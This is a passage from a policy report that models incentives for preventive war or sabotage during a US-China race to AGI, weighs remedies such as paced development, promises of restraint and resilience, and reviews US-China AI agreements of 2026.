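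An AGI monopolist might also run out of time to attack. It would have to recognise its advantage, agree that keeping it was worth a war, and find and destroy the right targets before its rival caught up. If McCaul's estimate is right, the United States would have three to five months between reaching AGI and losing its monopoly. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered action against China's nuclear programme for more than a year and a half without finding a plan they were willing to carry out. If the monopolist's lead compounded, it would have more time to attack but less need to.

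If China attacked to prevent an American AI monopoly, it would most likely use sabotage. China has the stronger reason to fear falling behind, but it has little chance of destroying enough American compute with conventional weapons. Delaney's estimates imply a 42% chance that China would both expect to be disempowered and delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney includes cyberattacks and other actions that might not lead to war, so this figure is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's low estimate for war.

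Stokes wanted officials to study the possibility of an American attack on a Chinese programme that was about to succeed. Such an attack seems the least likely of the three for now, because China would first have to overcome its shortage of compute and overtake the American companies, and the United States would have to notice in time.

None of this gives a reliable probability of war, but a simple example shows why it is likely to be small and why it could change quickly. Suppose each of the four variables has a 30% chance of favouring war. If they were independent, all four would favour war 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). They are not independent, because a leader who expects a rival to become dominant will probably also accept higher costs and expect more demands later. If the first variable still has a 30% chance of favouring war, but each of the others has a 60% chance when the first does, the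 total is about 6.5% (0.3 × 0.6³). That is eight times as high, even though leaders are no more likely to expect a decisive shift.

States outside the race might also attack. Russia has nuclear weapons and is years behind the leaders in AI, so it has no leading programme to lose if they retaliate. It might also fear a rival's decisive advantage more than China does, since it has less hope of catching up. But attacking American AI would risk nuclear war, just as a Chinese attack would, and Russia could not expect to delay both leaders for long. If it acted at all, it would have good reason to choose sabotage that it could blame on someone else.

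## What could lower the incentive to attack?

In Fearon's bargaining model, a declining state attacks when it expects to gain more from war now than from the best peace its rival can offer. Governments can make war less attractive by making the shift in power smaller or slower, by giving the declining state better reason to trust its rival afterwards, or by making it less vulnerable if the rival does pull ahead. Slowing the shift would probably help most, but it would require a kind of inspection that the United States and China have not agreed to. By December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to any limits.

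The earlier example shows how much each remedy would have to achieve. In it, the rising state's chance of winning a war will jump from 40% to 90%, and a war would do the declining state damage equal to one period's prize. For the declining state, war now is worth 5 and the best available peace is worth 1.

### Bargaining over power itself

In *Bargaining over Power* (2011), Thomas Chadefaux asked why a rising state doesn't agree to limit its rise. States sometimes do something like this when they abandon an arms programme or keep their troops out of a border zone. Chadefaux showed that if two fully informed states can negotiate over the sources of their power, a shift in power never leads to war.

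If the rising state agrees to cap its chance of winning at 45% and concedes the whole prize in the first period, peace is worth up to 5.05 to the declining state, slightly more than war. The rising state gets 4.95, compared with 3 from a war in which its losses equaled one period's prize. It gives up nine-tenths of its expected rise but is still better off than if it had fought, because both sides avoid the losses of war.

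A slower rise can have the same effect without requiring the rising state to give up its final position. In the earlier example, a rise spread over ten periods never led to an attack. An agreement to pace AI development might therefore be enough to prevent an attack, if each step were small and diplomats had time to adjust the bargain before the next one.

Chadefaux argues that if states still fight over a shift in power that both can foresee, negotiating over power must be impossible or not worthwhile. AI could easily present both problems. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan fixed the size of their battleship fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3, and each could count the others' battleships. States could check a limit on chips in a similar way, but the limit would not stop one of them from pulling ahead with better algorithms.

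Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same AI system may serve both civilian and military purposes, so inspectors would have to look into the secrets of companies and armed forces. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because it has few uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to important markets.

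Such a cartel could prevent some misunderstandings about weapons, but it would do little about a compounding lead. The AI systems that speed up AI research are commercial products or internal company tools, and nobody would label them military.

### Why states race when both would rather not

Even if two governments could observe a limit, each might prefer to break it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between steady and accelerated development. One will build AGI first and receive a benefit A, and the other will receive a smaller benefit B. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss r, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI, misuse or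 a war between great powers.

If its rival stays steady, a country that also stays steady can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − r. Subtracting the first from the second shows that it gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > r.

If its rival accelerates, the country suffers the loss r whether or not it accelerates too, so it always does better by accelerating. When the inequality holds, both countries therefore race, although each would be better off by r if neither did.

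With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 25%, the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a low and a high value of r.

| What the countries do | Payoff if r = 1 | Payoff if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay steady | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, its rival doesn't | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Its rival accelerates, it doesn't | 3 | 1 |

When r is 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries end up with 5 instead of 6. Inspections alone would not help, because each country would accelerate even if it were certain that the other was holding back. An agreement would also need penalties, or a better outcome for the country that comes second. If the second-place country were guaranteed more than 6, perhaps through access to the winner's AI, neither country would gain by racing alone.

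When r is 3, neither country wants to race alone, but each will race if it expects the other to. A country should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival is doing the same. At exactly two-thirds, racing and holding back are each worth about 4.3. Verification matters most in this case because it can give each country enough confidence to hold back, which it already prefers to do if its rival does too.

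The two governments may also disagree about r, and a shared danger restrains them only if both believe in it. If one thinks r is 1 and the other thinks it is 3, the first will race and the second will have to follow.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, earning smaller returns from AI along the way. With r = 1, a country will keep to its pace only if those returns are higher than if it raced alone. The difference has to be at least 0.11 a round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and at least 1 if the chance is 50%. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI still seems distant. In practice, AI companies probably earn more by moving faster, so the difference may well be negative.

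A country could also threaten to race if its rival broke the agreement, but only if it could detect the violation. Abraham and colleagues mention the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of restraint between adversaries, but it had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage to the possible choices and gets a worse result. Cooperation gives the United States and China the highest economic growth, but in a single round both choose sabotage. Repeating the game makes the competition more unstable, as does the possibility of powerful new weapons and preemptive strikes. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding shared risks that build up over time, so cooperation in this model also depends on both governments taking those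 risks seriously.

### A promise not to exploit a lead

If neither side will slow down, the leader can try to convince its rival that losing the race would not be a disaster. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could promise not to threaten other states' survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage.

How convincing the promise must be depends on what the rival already believes and on how damaging war would be. Suppose the leader gives the rival the whole prize now. If the leader later dominates the rival and exploits that dominance, the rival gets nothing. Otherwise, the rival gets half the prize in every later period. The table shows how sure the rival must be that a dominant leader would restrain itself.

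| Rival's estimate of the chance that the lead will bring dominance | Trust needed if war costs 1 | Trust needed if war costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89% | 22% |
| 50% | 78% | None |
| 20% | 44% | None |

A rival that is certain it will be dominated, and expects to lose little by attacking, will hold back only if it trusts a promise of restraint almost completely. If it has doubts about the lead, or expects heavy losses in a war, a much weaker promise is enough. A promise of restraint might therefore help to prevent a war between nuclear powers but fail to prevent covert sabotage, from which the attacker would expect to lose much less.

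Many ordinary ways of showing good intentions would not work here. Spending money on a gesture proves little, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding a war than a restrained one, and the gesture would cost it the same. A public promise puts the country's reputation at stake, but in Patell and Guest's model a promise works only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominance. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and a dominant United States would care less about what other countries thought. Even if a president is sincere, successors might not be, and power might change the president's own intentions.

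A deposit would create a more concrete penalty. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But a deposit that looks large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made very rich, and that country might also be able to take the chips back by force.

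Patell and Guest's most ambitious ideas would make it technically difficult for the United States to exploit its advantage. AI models might refuse to help attack another state's sovereignty, or weapons might fire only after detecting an enemy attack. A third mechanism would automatically cut power to important military data centres if the United States struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a similar diplomatic penalty. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

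These systems would be hard to trust. The United States might feed its own weapons false signs of an attack, or an enemy might hide a real attack from them. Developers still can't make AI models refuse certain requests reliably, and a model without the safeguard could be running in a secret data centre. An invention that an AI model helped to design for another purpose might also become a weapon later.

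Patell and Guest also suggest steps that need no new technology. AI companies could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike. The Defense Department could stop using waivers that restrict knowledge of its most secret programmes to a few members of Congress. But a rival might see special rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were coming, which would increase the fear the rules were meant to reduce.

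Patell and Guest acknowledge that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. This is a serious weakness, because a lead that visibly compounds would remove many of the rival's doubts. The United States would do better to start them early, while other governments still think dominance is unlikely. The promise might need to last only a few years if the rival expected to catch up.

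### Making second place survivable

A state that can protect itself doesn't have to rely on its rival's promises. In the example, if war would cause losses of 1, the declining state will keep the peace as long as it expects to keep about 44% of the prize after the shift. If the losses would be 4, 11% is enough. So when war would be very destructive, a state needs to protect only a small part of what is in dispute.

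Frelinger and Mueller base their AGI Rideout strategy on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as they change. They do not propose to win the AI race or to slow it down. If the strategy worked, American leaders would have less reason to panic about a Chinese breakthrough, and China would gain less from attacking American AI.

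Mazarr combines protection with reassurance in a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and could work together against shared threats such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. It would also hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI infrastructure, and prepare society for cyberattacks and other disasters. It would keep its ability to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences.

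A modest improvement in protection can change the decision to attack. In an earlier example, a strike had an even chance of success and an expected benefit of 0.86, while the attacker's expected loss was 0.7. If better defences reduced the chance of success to 40%, the expected benefit would fall to 0.68 and the strike would no longer be worthwhile. Protection also works against an unknown attacker. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller distinguishes protection from threats of retaliation, which are less credible against sabotage because the victim may not know whom to blame.

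But Chinese analysts could easily mistake Mazarr's strategy for preparation to race, because a country trying to reach superintelligence before anyone could stop it would also keep investing in AI while hiding and fortifying its data centres. Hiding the sites would make China rely more on suspicion to judge what was happening there. The American defences would also take years to build, and if Chinese leaders expected the data centres to be out of reach by next year, they would have a new reason to attack before then.

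Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive competitive edges. The report, which covers the risks of using AI, including ordinary accidents, presents this as a reason for the United States to invest in resilience, but a rival could see the same prospect as a reason to worry.

The objection is strongest for measures that protect AI development itself. Securing power grids, hospitals and banks against cyberattack makes a country safer without helping it train AI models, so it should cause less alarm.

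American resilience also does not make Chinese leaders less afraid of an American lead. For that, they would probably need to be confident that their nuclear weapons would survive whatever American AI could do. The United States could help by staying out of Chinese nuclear command systems and accepting that China will hide more of its weapons, though many American officials would dislike both steps.

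### What Washington and Beijing have agreed since May

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought the talks agreed on in Beijing in May would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Such insight could help prevent a mistaken attack, but it also gives each side a reason to be careful about what it reveals.

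Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House version uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI". The two countries also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

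On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week after the speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

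Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for US-China coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September, Trump had also been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In the racing model, this would mean that Trump seems to assign a lower value to r than Xi does, or a higher value to being first. But China is behind, which gives Xi an additional reason to favour limits, so his words are weak evidence that China would accept inspections.

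The day after the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding could make an accidental war less likely, but it does not address preventive war, which human leaders would choose deliberately.

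These agreements therefore leave the expected shift in power unchanged. They could still help in a crisis, because a government that suspected sabotage or saw a rival's AI behaving strangely would have someone to call before it acted. Exchanging test methods may also help both countries develop the skills and contacts that inspections would require.

Chip policy may be increasing the incentive to attack. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American restrictions as a test of the improved relations. The restrictions make a Chinese lead less likely, but they give Chinese leaders more reason to expect a lasting American one.

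Trump and Xi planned to meet once more in 2026, at a summit in the United States. They could use that meeting to make Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Neither side could be sure the other would keep it, but it would at least establish that both regard such an attack as an act of aggression.
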